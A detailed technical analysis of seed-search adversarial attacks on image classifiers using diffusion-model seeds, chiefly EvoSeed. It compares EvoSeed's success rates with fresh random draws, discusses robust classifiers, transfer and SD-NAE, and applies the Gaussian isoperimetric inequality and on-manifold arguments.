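Most of the numbers on seed search come from one CIFAR-10 experiment, which Kotyan and colleagues published in 2024. They paired random seeds with random CIFAR-10 labels and kept 10,000 pairs whose unaltered picture the target classifier read correctly. This removed seeds that would have counted as successes without any search. The attack success rate is therefore the share of these pairs for which the search found a misread picture within the bound.

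The two generators, EDM-VP and EDM-VE, share the EDM sampler but have different network architectures. The four target classifiers differ in their training. One was trained in the ordinary way, and another comes from work on corruptions such as blur and noise. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained the other two in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* to resist small pixel changes, measured in the L2 norm for one and the L∞ norm for the other.

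These are the results with EDM-VP. The second column gives the share of images generated without seed search that each classifier misread.

| Target classifier | Misread without search | Success at ε = 0.1 | Success at ε = 0.2 | Success at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.20% | 75.92% | 91.91% | 97.03% |
| Corruption-robust | 3.68% | 67.86% | 87.73% | 94.15% |
| L2-robust | 3.90% | 81.66% | 96.11% | 98.45% |
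| L∞-robust | 6.70% | 85.56% | 97.98% | 99.76% |

For nearly every image that the classifier labeled correctly, the search found one that it mislabeled after changing each seed coordinate by at most 0.3 standard deviations. With a limit of ε = 0.1, the success rate was still rising when the search stopped after 100 generations, so a longer search would have found more.

With EDM-VE, every rate was within 0.7 percentage points of the corresponding rate in the table. EDM-VP found more adversarial pictures than EDM-VE in only 5 of the 12 comparisons, although Kotyan and colleagues write that it finds slightly more. An earlier version of their paper gave 92.80% for the standard classifier at ε = 0.3, about four points lower than the later figure, so small differences between these rates are not very reliable.

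The earlier version also shows which wrong labels the classifiers gave. They often mistook cats and dogs for each other, and they misread ships mostly as airplanes. Less obviously, they also often mistook birds and trucks for each other.

For larger images, the evidence is mostly a set of examples, such as the volcano that F labelled "parachute" with a confidence of only 0.02. No label scored higher, so the remaining confidence must have been spread over at least 49 other labels. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, the top label always has a confidence of at least 0.1, but its lead over the next label can still be tiny. The success rates in the table count every misreading equally, regardless of that margin.

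Kotyan and colleagues also show pictures that got past content filters, but they give no success rates for them.

### How many fresh draws would do as well

A success rate of 97% is hard to judge without knowing how often newly drawn seeds would succeed. Kotyan and colleagues did not report that rate (their random baseline shifts a given seed instead of replacing it), but their figures are enough to estimate it.

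If F misreads a share r of ordinary generated pictures, the chance of at least one misreading in n fresh draws is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For the standard classifier, r is 0.042. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 70% in 28 draws, the number of images in one generation of the CIFAR-10 search. In 100 draws it is about 98.6%, which is higher than EvoSeed's success rate at any of the three bounds.

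The same formula gives the number of fresh draws needed to equal each success rate in the table above.

| Target classifier | Draws to match ε = 0.1 | Draws to match ε = 0.2 | Draws to match ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34 | 59 | 82 |
| Corruption-robust | 31 | 56 | 76 |
| L2-robust | 43 | 82 | 105 |
| L∞-robust | 28 | 57 | 87 |

EvoSeed stops as soon as it succeeds, so on average it generates fewer pictures than its maximum of 2,800. For some seeds, it may even generate fewer than these numbers. But for finding any misread picture of a cat, the search has no demonstrated advantage over generating a hundred pictures of cats and keeping the ones that F misclassifies.

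This calculation assumes that the draws are independent and that F misreads every class equally often. The first assumption is true by construction if each seed is a new Gaussian sample, but the second is surely false. Unequal rates make fresh draws less effective, because the searcher may have to work with a class that F rarely misreads. Suppose that F misreads half of the classes 1.4% of the time and the other half 7% of the time, so that the average is still 4.2%. The average chance of success then falls to about 60% for 28 draws and 88% for 100, and matching EvoSeed's 97.03% takes about 200 draws, still a small fraction of 2,800. A class that F almost never misreads would need many more draws, and a table of error rates by class would show how common such classes are.

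The bounded search adds the ability to find an error near a *given* seed, so a tester can compare the starting picture, which F classifies correctly, with the misread one and see what changed. The 97.03% is best read to mean that, for at least 97% of correctly classified seeds, a box of half-width 0.3 around the seed contains another seed whose picture the standard classifier labels differently from the condition.

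### Why training against small changes did not help

The two classifiers from Wang and colleagues had the best published resistance to small pixel changes on CIFAR-10 in 2023. But EvoSeed succeeded against them more often than against the standard classifier, at every bound and with both generators.

The limited range of L∞ training explains only part of this result. The training covers changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value, but a seed change of 0.1 or more can alter a picture well beyond that range, where the training gives no protection. This would leave the L∞-trained classifiers about as exposed as the standard one, but it doesn't explain why they did worse.

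Kotyan and colleagues suggest that the robust classifiers learned from slightly shifted data, citing small differences in the FID of the found pictures. This is hard to believe, because these two classifiers trained mainly on pictures from essentially the same generator that EvoSeed later used to attack them. Wang and colleagues made generated pictures 70% of every training batch when they had a million of them, and 80% when they had more. The generator was the class-conditional VP version of EDM, and the condition served as the label.

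The robust classifiers also classify unsearched generated pictures about as well as real ones. Wang and colleagues' best L∞ classifiers, in two sizes, classified 92.4% and 93.3% of real test photographs correctly. When Kotyan and colleagues tested unsearched EDM-VP pictures, the L∞-robust classifier agreed with the condition on 93.3% of them. For the L2 classifiers, the figures are 95.2% and 95.5% on photographs and 96.1% on generated pictures. A harmful shift in the training data should have shown up in these figures, before any search.

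A more mundane explanation is that a classifier with more ordinary errors has more of them near any given seed. This fits the L∞-robust classifier, which misreads 6.70% of unsearched pictures. In the table of fresh draws, that classifier looks no weaker than the standard one, with 28, 57 and 87 draws against 34, 59 and 82. The explanation fails for the L2-robust classifier, which makes slightly fewer ordinary errors than the standard one, yet EvoSeed fooled it more often.

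The way these classifiers assign confidence may account for the rest. Wang and colleagues used a method called TRADES, which minimizes

(error on the picture x) + β · (largest change in F's confidences when x moves by up to the limit)

with β = 5 for CIFAR-10. The second term trains F to change its confidences slowly as the picture changes. They also used label smoothing, which sets the training target for the right label somewhat below 1 and gives the remainder to the other labels. Both measures should make F less certain and smoother.

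Smoother confidence scores could help EvoSeed. Low confidence alone makes no difference to CMA-ES, which only needs to rank its proposals. But a standard classifier is often so certain that several proposals score 1 to within rounding error, so CMA-ES can't rank them. When the scores do differ, they may vary erratically from one proposal to the next. A smoother classifier gives rankings that guide the search more reliably towards a misread image. If this explains the robust classifiers' disadvantage, it should disappear when the search ignores confidence. In the random-shift runs, the standard classifier did err more often than either robust one, but the images were too distorted for this to be strong evidence.

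Several explanations fit these results, because there were only four classifiers and they differ in size and training data as well as in method. A cleaner test would train two copies of one network on the same EDM images, one with the second TRADES term and one without it, and run EvoSeed on both.

### Transfer between classifiers

Kotyan and colleagues then tested the images found by searching against each classifier on the other three. The table shows how often each classifier misread them, again for EDM-VP. The top row repeats the error rates without search.

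| Pictures found against | Standard | Corruption-robust | L2-robust | L∞-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (no search) | 4.20% | 3.68% | 3.90% | 6.70% |
| Standard | – | 19.78% | 15.02% | 21.61% |
| Corruption-robust | 48.53% | – | 30.76% | 39.81% |
| L2-robust | 37.30% | 38.89% | – | 73.60% |
| L∞-robust | 28.77% | 26.79% | 36.61% | – |

Pictures found by searching against the standard classifier transfer least. The other three classifiers misread 15% to 22% of them, three to five times their ordinary error rate. Kotyan and colleagues take the low transfer as an indirect sign that these pictures lie closer to the original dataset. It may instead reflect the standard classifier's sensitivity to faint pixel patterns that the pixel-robust classifiers have learned to ignore. A search against the standard classifier could exploit such patterns and produce pictures that the other classifiers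 read correctly.

The highest rate in the table is 73.60%, for pictures found against the L2-robust classifier and given to the L∞-robust one. In the other direction the rate is about half that, 36.61%. The two classifiers come from the same team and the same training recipe, so they would naturally share weaknesses. The difference between the two rates may arise because EvoSeed stops searching at the first misread picture. The L∞-robust classifier errs more easily, so a picture needs to be only slightly off to fool it, and the L2-robust classifier can often still read that picture correctly. If this explanation is right, transfer should rise when the search continues past the first misreading, which someone with EvoSeed's code could easily test.

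Kotyan and colleagues write that images found against the L2-robust classifier have a transfer rate of about 60%. That matches the average in the earlier version of their paper, but that average includes the L2-robust classifier's own 98.40%. The figures in the newer version average 50% without that classifier.

These results also lack an important comparison with unsearched pictures. Some unsearched pictures that the standard classifier misreads would fool the other classifiers too, because some pictures are hard for every classifier and some show the wrong object. The standard classifier should misread about 420 of 10,000 unsearched pictures, and it would be easy to count how many of those the other three also misread. If the share is well above 22%, the search is mostly finding errors peculiar to one classifier. Kotyan and colleagues argue from limited transfer that the classifier is at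 fault, but without this count it's hard to judge how limited the transfer is.

### The comparison with SD-NAE

Kotyan and colleagues compared EvoSeed with the method in *SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) on 300 pictures of ImageNet classes. The *SD-NAE* method keeps the seed fixed and uses gradients to change the numerical code for the class word in the prompt. Both methods used a small version of Stable Diffusion.

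Against ResNet-50, SD-NAE succeeded in 36.20% to 42.00% of attempts, depending on its settings. EvoSeed succeeded in 35.50% with its bound ε set to 0.1, 50.00% at 0.2 and 63.67% at 0.3. It therefore did better than every SD-NAE setting at the two wider bounds but worse than all of them at 0.1, although Kotyan and colleagues present it as the more successful method. Against ViT-L/14, EvoSeed did better at all three bounds, reaching 30.59%, 46.33% and 54.67%, while SD-NAE reached at most 28.00%.

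With 300 attempts, each rate has a margin of error of five or six percentage points. The differences at ε = 0.1 are therefore too small to show which method is better on either classifier, but the lead at 0.3 is far too large to be chance. Four of the rates can't come from 300 attempts, since they don't work out to a whole number of pictures. A rate of 35.50%, for example, would mean 106.5 pictures. The other three are EvoSeed's 30.59% and SD-NAE's 36.20% and 22.90%. These four rates probably come from numbers of attempts other than 300.

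The SD-NAE figures look fair. Lin and colleagues had reported a 43.5% success rate against ResNet-50 in their own test, which made 200 attempts across ten classes from starting images that the classifier labeled correctly. Their count was stricter than EvoSeed's because it required the image to still show the requested class.

The two methods probably used very different amounts of computation. Lin and colleagues took 20 gradient steps per attempt, with one picture per step. At the picture size they used, 128 by 128, the seed has 1,024 numbers and EvoSeed's default population is 24, which allows up to 2,400 pictures over 100 generations. A gradient step takes several times as much computation as generating a picture, but that doesn't make up for 120 times as many pictures. How the two methods would rank with equal computation is an open question.

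Lin and colleagues also tried gradient search on the seed itself, and it succeeded in only 10% of attempts. This casts some doubt on the idea that gradients would greatly reduce the computation needed for seed search. They suggest that the many denoising steps between seed and picture interfere with the gradient. A simpler explanation may be that the search could not move far enough to show how useful the gradients were. Their optimizer, Adam, moves each number by roughly its learning rate at every step, and the learning rate was 0.001. If the seed runs used the same settings, 20 steps could move a coordinate by only about 0.02, a fifth of EvoSeed's tightest bound.

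How Lin and colleagues chose their classes also bears on the assumption that F misreads all classes equally often. They generated 100 pictures for each of 100 random ImageNet classes and dropped the 75 classes on which ResNet-50 was less than 90% accurate. In those classes, ResNet-50 misread more than one picture in ten without any search, so ten fresh draws would usually contain an error. With this small generator, misread pictures were hard to find only in the 25 classes they kept.

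### A similar search with human judges

No independent replication of EvoSeed turned up. The closest study is *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), by Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues. They wrote their own seed search to test image classifiers, then asked people what the images it found showed.

Their search is a genetic algorithm that starts from a seed whose picture F reads correctly and makes 25 slightly altered copies. It scores each copy by F's confidence in the requested class minus its highest confidence in any other class, so a negative score means F misreads the picture. The algorithm keeps the ten seeds with the lowest scores, splices pairs of them together, adds a little Gaussian noise to the results and repeats, for up to 250 rounds. It doubles the strength of the noise after any round that brings no improvement. It keeps each coordinate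 within the range seen in ordinary seeds but does not limit the distance from the starting seed, so the search can move much further from that seed than EvoSeed's can.

Maryam and colleagues generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they fine-tuned for each task. The classifiers were older convolutional networks, mostly VGG networks. Two people on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each picture, either choosing a class or saying that it showed nothing of the right kind. The researchers dropped a picture if the two disagreed about whether it was valid. With the larger of two starting noise strengths, the search found a misread picture for every starting seed.

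| Task | Misread pictures found | Judged valid | Still judged to show the requested class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 |

By the usual measure, all five attacks succeeded 100% of the time. But people confirmed the requested class in only 37 of the 87 CIFAR-10 pictures (43%) and 4 of the 95 house number pictures. They confirmed it in 86% of the pizza pictures, so the drop from 100% depends heavily on the subject. These shares are somewhat low because a picture counts as unconfirmed if the two judges disagreed.

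The 43% can't be applied directly to EvoSeed's CIFAR-10 results, because EvoSeed's bound is meant to keep the requested object in the picture and its generator was made for CIFAR-10, not adapted from a text-to-image model. Maryam and colleagues also lowered the guidance scale from 3.5 for the starting pictures to 1.4 during the search, so the weaker guidance, rather than the change of seed, may have caused some of the misreadings and lost objects. Still, a search can score 100% even when most of the images it finds fail the definition of an adversarial example, and EvoSeed reports no human labels that would rule this out for its own success rates.

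This search compares even less favourably with fresh draws than EvoSeed does. On CIFAR-10, F had already misread 13 of the first 100 pictures. At that rate, finding a new error takes about eight fresh draws on average, whereas the search took 14 rounds of 25 pictures, or about 350. The gap is wide, although the change in guidance makes the comparison less exact and nobody labelled the 13 early errors to see how many were the generator's mistakes.

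The same study ran the same search on GANs and variational autoencoders, another older type of generator. On CIFAR-10 with the larger noise strength, the GAN produced 5 misread pictures of the requested class and the autoencoder produced 4, compared with 37 for the diffusion model. (The paper's text reports 32 times as many as the GAN, but 32 seems to be the difference between 37 and 5, not the ratio.) So diffusion models seem to be better for this purpose, at least for photographs. For handwritten digits with the same noise strength, the GAN produced 42 and the diffusion model 12.

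All of these classifiers date from before 2025, and no tests of seed search on classifiers released in 2025 or 2026 were found. The closest recent work, Wang and Cullina's 2026 method, has a different starting point because it searches the noise added to a real photograph. Whether EvoSeed's success rates would hold for current classifiers is unknown. A more accurate classifier would misread fewer images from freshly drawn seeds, and a directed search has the most to gain when such misreadings are rare.

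## Why a misread image usually lies close to any starting seed

The standard classifier in the CIFAR-10 experiment misread only 4.2% of ordinary generated pictures, yet EvoSeed found a misread picture near almost every seed it started from. This is possible because the seed space has 3,072 dimensions, where a set containing 4.2% of all seeds comes within a short distance of nearly all the others, whatever its shape.

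### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Borell, and separately Sudakov and Tsirelson, published the result behind this in the 1970s. Fix the condition, and let p be the probability that F misreads the picture from a fresh draw. Then

share of seeds within distance r of a misread seed ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r)

Distance here means straight-line distance. Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns that probability back into x.

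For p = 0.042, Φ⁻¹(p) is −1.73. At r = 2 the right-hand side is Φ(0.27), so about 61% of seeds have a misread seed within a distance of 2. At r = 4 it is Φ(2.27), or 98.8%. These shares include the 4.2% of seeds that F already misreads; among seeds that F reads correctly, the shares are 59% and 98.8%.

A distance of 4 is short. Two independent seeds with 3,072 coordinates lie about √(2 × 3,072) = 78 apart.

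The number of coordinates does not appear in the inequality, and a simple case shows why. Suppose F misreads exactly those seeds whose component along one fixed direction is above 1.73. For a Gaussian seed, that component is a draw from the standard bell curve, however many coordinates the seed has. It is above −2.27 in 98.8% of seeds, so for those seeds a move of 4 along that direction is enough to reach an error. The move need not change the components along the other 3,071 directions, which account for nearly all of the distance between two seeds.

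A flat-sided set like this one, called a half-space, is the worst case for someone looking for errors, because any other set with the same probability has at least as many seeds within r of it. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows how much closer scattered errors can be, with an example that divides the seed space into unit cubes alternating between two labels, like a chessboard. With n coordinates, the chance that a seed lies within η of the other label is at least 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ. For n = 3,072 and η = 0.002 this is 99.8%, compared with 0.16% if one flat boundary divides the seeds equally between the two labels.

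Improving the classifier pushes its errors away very slowly.

| Share of pictures misread (p) | Half of all seeds have an error within | 99% of seeds have an error within | Fresh draws to find an error, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 1.73 | 4.05 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.42 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 7.08 | 1,000,000 |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, errors become 42,000 times rarer, but the distance within which 99% of seeds have one less than doubles. Because the distance grows so slowly as errors become rarer, unequal error rates between classes also matter little. If F misreads 7% of one class and 1.4% of another, half of the seeds have an error within a distance of 1.48 for the first class and 2.20 for the second. These distances are the largest that the inequality allows, so the real ones could be shorter.

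The inequality also applies to seeds whose images two classifiers both misread. If both misread the same 1% of images, at least half of all seeds lie within a distance of 2.33 of a seed that produces one of those images. Fawzi and colleagues prove a similar theorem and offer it as an explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers.

### From seeds to pictures

Fawzi and colleagues were mainly interested in how little a *picture* has to change before its label does. To get from seeds to pictures, they assume that the generator is smooth, in the sense that

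distance between G(z) and G(z′) ≤ ω(distance between z and z′)

for some increasing function ω. The simplest case is ω(t) = L · t, where L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most by which the generator can stretch a distance.

Their proof first traces each of F's label regions back to the seeds that produce it. It then uses the isoperimetric inequality to show that most seeds lie close to a seed with another label. Finally, smoothness turns a short distance between seeds into a limited distance between pictures. If F gives no label to more than half of all pictures, the result is

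share of pictures within η of a differently labelled one ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−s²/2)

where s is the seed distance for which ω(s) = η. In the Lipschitz case s is η/L, so at η = 2L the share is at least 83%. If the pictures are scaled to be about as long as the seeds, whose length is about √n, then 2L is a small change whenever L is far below √n. The theorem holds for any classifier, even a perfect one, because it concerns changes of label and not errors.

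A conditional diffusion model meets some of these premises, since its seeds are Gaussian by construction and G is a function when the sampler is deterministic. The limit of one half per label fails, because with a fixed condition F gives most pictures the same label. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) fixes this by treating each class separately. It guarantees a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + η/L), minus a small allowance for seeds around which the generator stretches distances by more than a factor of L.

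The smoothness premise is the doubtful one. In *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025) examined two-dimensional slices through the seed space of a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a DDIM sampler. They found regions where the picture changes gradually, separated by boundaries where it changes abruptly, and they describe L as divergent at those boundaries. No one can tell from a finite set of pictures whether L is infinite or just very large, but neither gives a useful guarantee.

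*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, a 2026 paper on generators that choose actions, gives a general reason to expect this by showing that a generator with a small L cannot cover many well-separated kinds of output. It also notes that most networks have some finite L. *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025) derives a bound for DDPM pictures in which each sampling step has its own stretching constant. These constants can multiply into a very large L, such as the 9,000 in the earlier 50-step example. At that value, the picture can change completely without violating the theorem.

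Even for GANs, the guarantee about pictures is weak. Zhang and colleagues estimated L for BigGAN, a class-conditional GAN, by comparing each of 1,000 seeds with 2,000 neighbours and recording the largest stretch. They got 12.4 for tabby cats and 14.5 for jeeps, but note that this method underestimates L. For a classifier that misreads 15% of ordinary pictures, the theorem then guarantees an error within a picture distance of 3 for only 20% of pictures. In practice, attacks at that distance succeeded on 72% of pictures against the best classifier they trained. They conclude that the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable does not carry over to real image distributions.

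The measurements of Fawzi and colleagues also suggest that smoothness is the weakest part of the argument. Using a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with 100-coordinate seeds, they searched for the distance within which a quarter of cases had a differently labelled neighbour. The theorem's limit was four to six times the distance they found among seeds, and 12 to 21 times the distance they found among pictures. The GAN was unconditional, so the pictured object itself may have changed in some cases.

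Seed search does not require the generator to be smooth. Fawzi and colleagues point out that their bound holds for *any* generator if one measures distance between seeds. Without smoothness, however, there is no guarantee that the misread image will resemble the starting one.

### Adversarial spheres and the later objections

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) made a similar argument without a generator in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first released as *Adversarial Spheres*. Their data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. A small network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors, on average 0.18 away from a random starting point. Among 10,000 random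 points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. If the sphere's radius were scaled up to the typical length of a Gaussian seed with 500 coordinates, the distance of 0.18 would become about 4.

*Adversarial Spheres* proves that the average distance to the nearest error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/√n, which is the half-space distance rescaled to a sphere of radius 1. In its experiments, trained networks with very different architectures came close to this limit.

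The theorem gives no guarantee for a classifier that makes no errors. Another of their networks, whose design suited the task, learned to separate the spheres perfectly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method, which produces a classifier for the same data that is nearly perfect even under attack. Neither result contradicts the theorem, because p is close to zero in both cases.

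Photographs are a harder case because they do not spread evenly in all directions. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of handwritten digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to an error was only 1.3. Geometry therefore did not prevent this network from being much more robust.

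Recent work supports this. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that the images of a class occupy an ever smaller part of the space as resolution rises, which casts doubt on the premises of most such theorems. They also found that adversarial changes get easier to make as resolution rises, but they do not settle why. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

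This objection applies to photographs but not to seeds. A seed is drawn from a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, so the inequality holds for seeds as stated.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) measured how close real errors come to the half-space case for photographs with added Gaussian noise. For the five classifiers tested, the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error found was close to the half-space value. I found no similar measurement for the seeds of a diffusion model. Which seeds lead to errors depends on the generator as well as on F, so the set of those seeds could have a quite different shape.

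### Distance and change per coordinate

The inequality limits the length of the change to a seed, but EvoSeed limits the change to each coordinate. A change of length 4 spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates alters each by 0.07, which is within EvoSeed's bound of 0.1 to 0.3. A change of the same length in a single coordinate would far exceed that bound.

Without knowing the direction, we can guarantee very little about the box that EvoSeed searches. The box contains every seed within a straight-line distance of ε of the starting seed, so at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε) of all seeds have an error in their box. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) proves bounds of this form for a family of distance measures. No better guarantee is possible, because F's errors might all depend on one coordinate of the seed.

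That case is unlikely, since there is little reason for so much to depend on one noise value in a generator. If F's errors instead form a half-space in a random direction, changing every coordinate by ε can move the seed along that direction by about 0.8 · ε · √3,072, or 4.4 for ε = 0.1. The table compares both cases with EvoSeed's results for the standard classifier. Each share is a fraction of the seeds whose images F classifies correctly.

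| Search bound ε | Guaranteed to have an error in the box | EvoSeed found one | Would have one if errors form a half-space in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 75.92% | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 91.91% | nearly 100% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 97.03% | nearly 100% |

The inequality therefore explains EvoSeed's success rates only if we also assume that F's errors depend on many coordinates at once. EvoSeed's results support this assumption, because a single-coordinate half-space would have limited EvoSeed to the values in the second column.

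### A nearby error can still be hard to find

The inequality guarantees that a misread seed exists nearby but does not show in which direction it lies. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. They also warn that a failed search does not show that there are no errors.

Random steps are nearly useless for reaching a half-space. A step of length 4 in a random direction typically moves a seed only about 0.07 along any given direction. To cross a boundary 1.73 away, the step would need a component 24 standard deviations above average, so no realistic number of tries would succeed. A search that ranks its proposals can do much better because it can accumulate small gains from each round.

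By the same reasoning, RandSeed should almost always fail. If it moves each coordinate independently by up to 0.1, as described, 2,800 tries would reach an error from only about 6% of seeds, including those F misreads from the start. But Kotyan and colleagues report that it succeeded on 57.1% against the standard classifier. Perhaps F's errors are scattered more like the chessboard, with some very close to the seed in many directions.

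A simpler explanation may be that the program added the *same* random number to every coordinate of the seed. RandSeed's pictures were badly distorted and shifted towards white, although independent changes of this size raise the variance of a seed by only 0.3%. Adding the same number everywhere would move the seed by up to 5.5 in the direction that changes the average of the noise, which could plausibly cause both the whitening and the high success rate. This is a guess that would need to be checked against the code.

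The inequality also supports the earlier suggestion that the gradient search in *SD-NAE*, which succeeded 10% of the time, could not move the seed far enough. A limit of 0.02 on each of 1,024 coordinates lets the whole seed move by at most 0.64. If the misread seeds formed a half-space and made up 5% of all seeds, about 11% of correctly read seeds would lie within that distance of an error.

### Which errors the inequality counts

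The 4.2% counts every disagreement between F's label and the condition, so it may include pictures in which the generator drew the wrong object.

The inequality applies to these generator mistakes as well as to F's errors. If each accounts for half of the 4.2%, half of all seeds lie within 2.03 of a picture that F really misreads, and half lie within 2.03 of a picture of the wrong object. If only one in a hundred of the disagreements came from F, half of all seeds would still lie within 3.34 of a classifier error. But the generator's mistakes could then be as close as 1.73, and a search that stops at the first disagreement would probably reach one of them first.

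## Whether the found images stay on the generator's data manifold

A fresh draw that F misreads comes from an ordinary seed by construction. A search changes the seed, so its finds have no such guarantee. Kotyan and colleagues nevertheless describe EvoSeed's images as close to the training distribution. Researchers often put this kind of claim as "the images are on-manifold", where the manifold is the set of realistic images, a tiny part of the space of all pixel arrays. The phrase can mean at least three things:

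- The generator can produce the image, because some seed leads to it.
- The seed is one that a Gaussian draw could plausibly have given.
- The image is probable among real images.

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

### Almost any picture has a seed

If a deterministic sampler works on pixels, its ability to produce an image is very weak evidence that the image lies on the data manifold. EDM's sampling rule can be run from noise to image or from image to noise. Running it on any array of pixels from a noise level near 0 up to 80, then dividing the result by 80, gives a seed. Running the rule back down from that seed returns the original array. If the rule is smooth, two paths never meet, so each image has exactly one seed for each condition.

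Television static therefore has a seed under the condition "volcano". So does a photograph with an L∞ attack pattern added, the kind of image people usually mean by "off-manifold". Real samplers take finite steps and can be reversed only approximately, so a few arrays might have no seed, but nothing suggests that these would be the unrealistic ones.

As a simple model of such seeds, suppose that real pictures followed a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation s differed between directions, with a large s for overall brightness and a small s for a fine checkerboard pattern. The sampler would then multiply each component of the seed by the matching s. If s is 0.1 for the checkerboard, a picture with the pattern at strength 1 needs a seed component of 10, which is possible but would almost never be drawn at random.

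A latent diffusion model is more restricted because its decoder, the network that expands latent arrays into pixels, outputs far more numbers than it takes in. Stable Diffusion's images lie on a surface of at most 16,384 dimensions, which excludes almost all pixel arrays. The decoder therefore cannot produce most fine pixel patterns, including most L∞ attack patterns.

The decoder limits how a picture can look up close, but it does much less to keep the content realistic. Diffusion in latent space is reversible, as it is on pixels, so every latent array has a seed, including arrays that no real photograph would compress to, and the decoder turns each of them into some picture.

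### Why an ordinary seed can give an improbable picture

For a reversible pixel-space sampler, a standard formula gives the generator's own probability density at the picture x = G(z, c):

log p(x) = log N(z) − log |det dG/dz|

Here N(z) is the Gaussian density of the seed, and dG/dz is the matrix of derivatives of each pixel value with respect to each seed coordinate. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the generator scales a small volume around z. If that factor is 2, the same probability spreads over twice the volume and the density halves.

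Among ordinary seeds, the determinant term can easily matter more than log N(z). For seeds with 3,072 coordinates, log N(z) has a standard deviation of about 39 across draws. If the generator stretches every direction by 10% more around one seed than around another, the determinant term differs between them by 3,072 × ln 1.1, or about 293.

An ordinary seed can produce a rare image. Suppose one seed coordinate determines where an animal falls on a scale from husky (−1) to wolf (+1), and coordinate values between −0.005 and 0.005 cover every animal in between. A coordinate value of 0.001 is ordinary. But the generator stretches this band 200-fold, from a width of 0.01 to a width of 2, so the density of each in-between animal is only 1/200 of the seed's density. About 0.4% of draws give an in-between animal.

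A search that stops as soon as F's output changes could easily end in such a band. The seed would then pass any test of whether it is ordinary, even though the generator almost never makes that kind of picture. The abrupt boundaries that Lobashev and colleagues found in a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggest that such bands exist in real generators.

The formula gives the density under the generator, which only approximates the density of real images. If a generator often produces a frog when prompted for a mushroom, frogs have a high p(x) under that condition, although few real photographs labelled "mushroom" show only a frog. For a latent model, the formula applies to the latent array. The decoded images have no density over pixels because they lie on a surface with no volume in pixel space.

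A high density is not in itself a good sign either. In the simple Gaussian model above, the densest picture is the average of all pictures, a featureless blur. A better test is whether log p(x) falls within the range of ordinary generated pictures.

### Where ordinary seeds lie

The same thing happens with seeds. The densest seed is the one with every coordinate at 0, but no one ever draws anything close to it. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, give the density of a seed's length r, which for n coordinates is proportional to

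rⁿ⁻¹ · exp(−r²/2)

The first factor reflects the amount of space at distance r from the centre, which grows extremely fast with r when n is large. The second factor is the Gaussian density, which falls as r grows. Their product peaks sharply near √n, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 for any large n.

A Stable Diffusion seed with 16,384 coordinates therefore has a length of about 128, and nearly all such seeds have lengths between 126 and 130. This thin shell contains the typical set, the region where nearly all draws fall, but it also contains seeds that have the right length and are extremely unusual in other ways.

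Random changes to a seed's coordinates raise its expected squared length from n to n(1 + v), if the changes are independent of the seed and have mean zero and mean square v. Changes spread uniformly between −ε and ε have v = ε²/3. If every coordinate moves up or down by exactly ε, v = ε².

For n = 16,384 and ε = 0.3, the seed's length grows from 128 to 129.9 (2.7 standard deviations) when the changes are uniformly distributed, and to 133.6 (8 standard deviations) when every change is at the limit. The table gives the growth in standard deviations for two seed sizes.

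| Search bound ε | 3,072 coordinates, uniform | 3,072 coordinates, all at the limit | 16,384 coordinates, uniform | 16,384 coordinates, all at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 21.4 |

EvoSeed's early proposals should fall between the two cases, because its large starting step size puts most coordinates at the limit. For a CIFAR-10 seed at ε = 0.3, the expected growth is about 2.9 standard deviations. The bottom row matters for the illustrations with larger generators, where Kotyan and colleagues set ε to 0.5 and the seeds could be far longer than any plausible Gaussian draw.

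The extra length may or may not harm the picture, but a program can easily prevent the increase by rescaling each changed seed to its original length before generating the picture.

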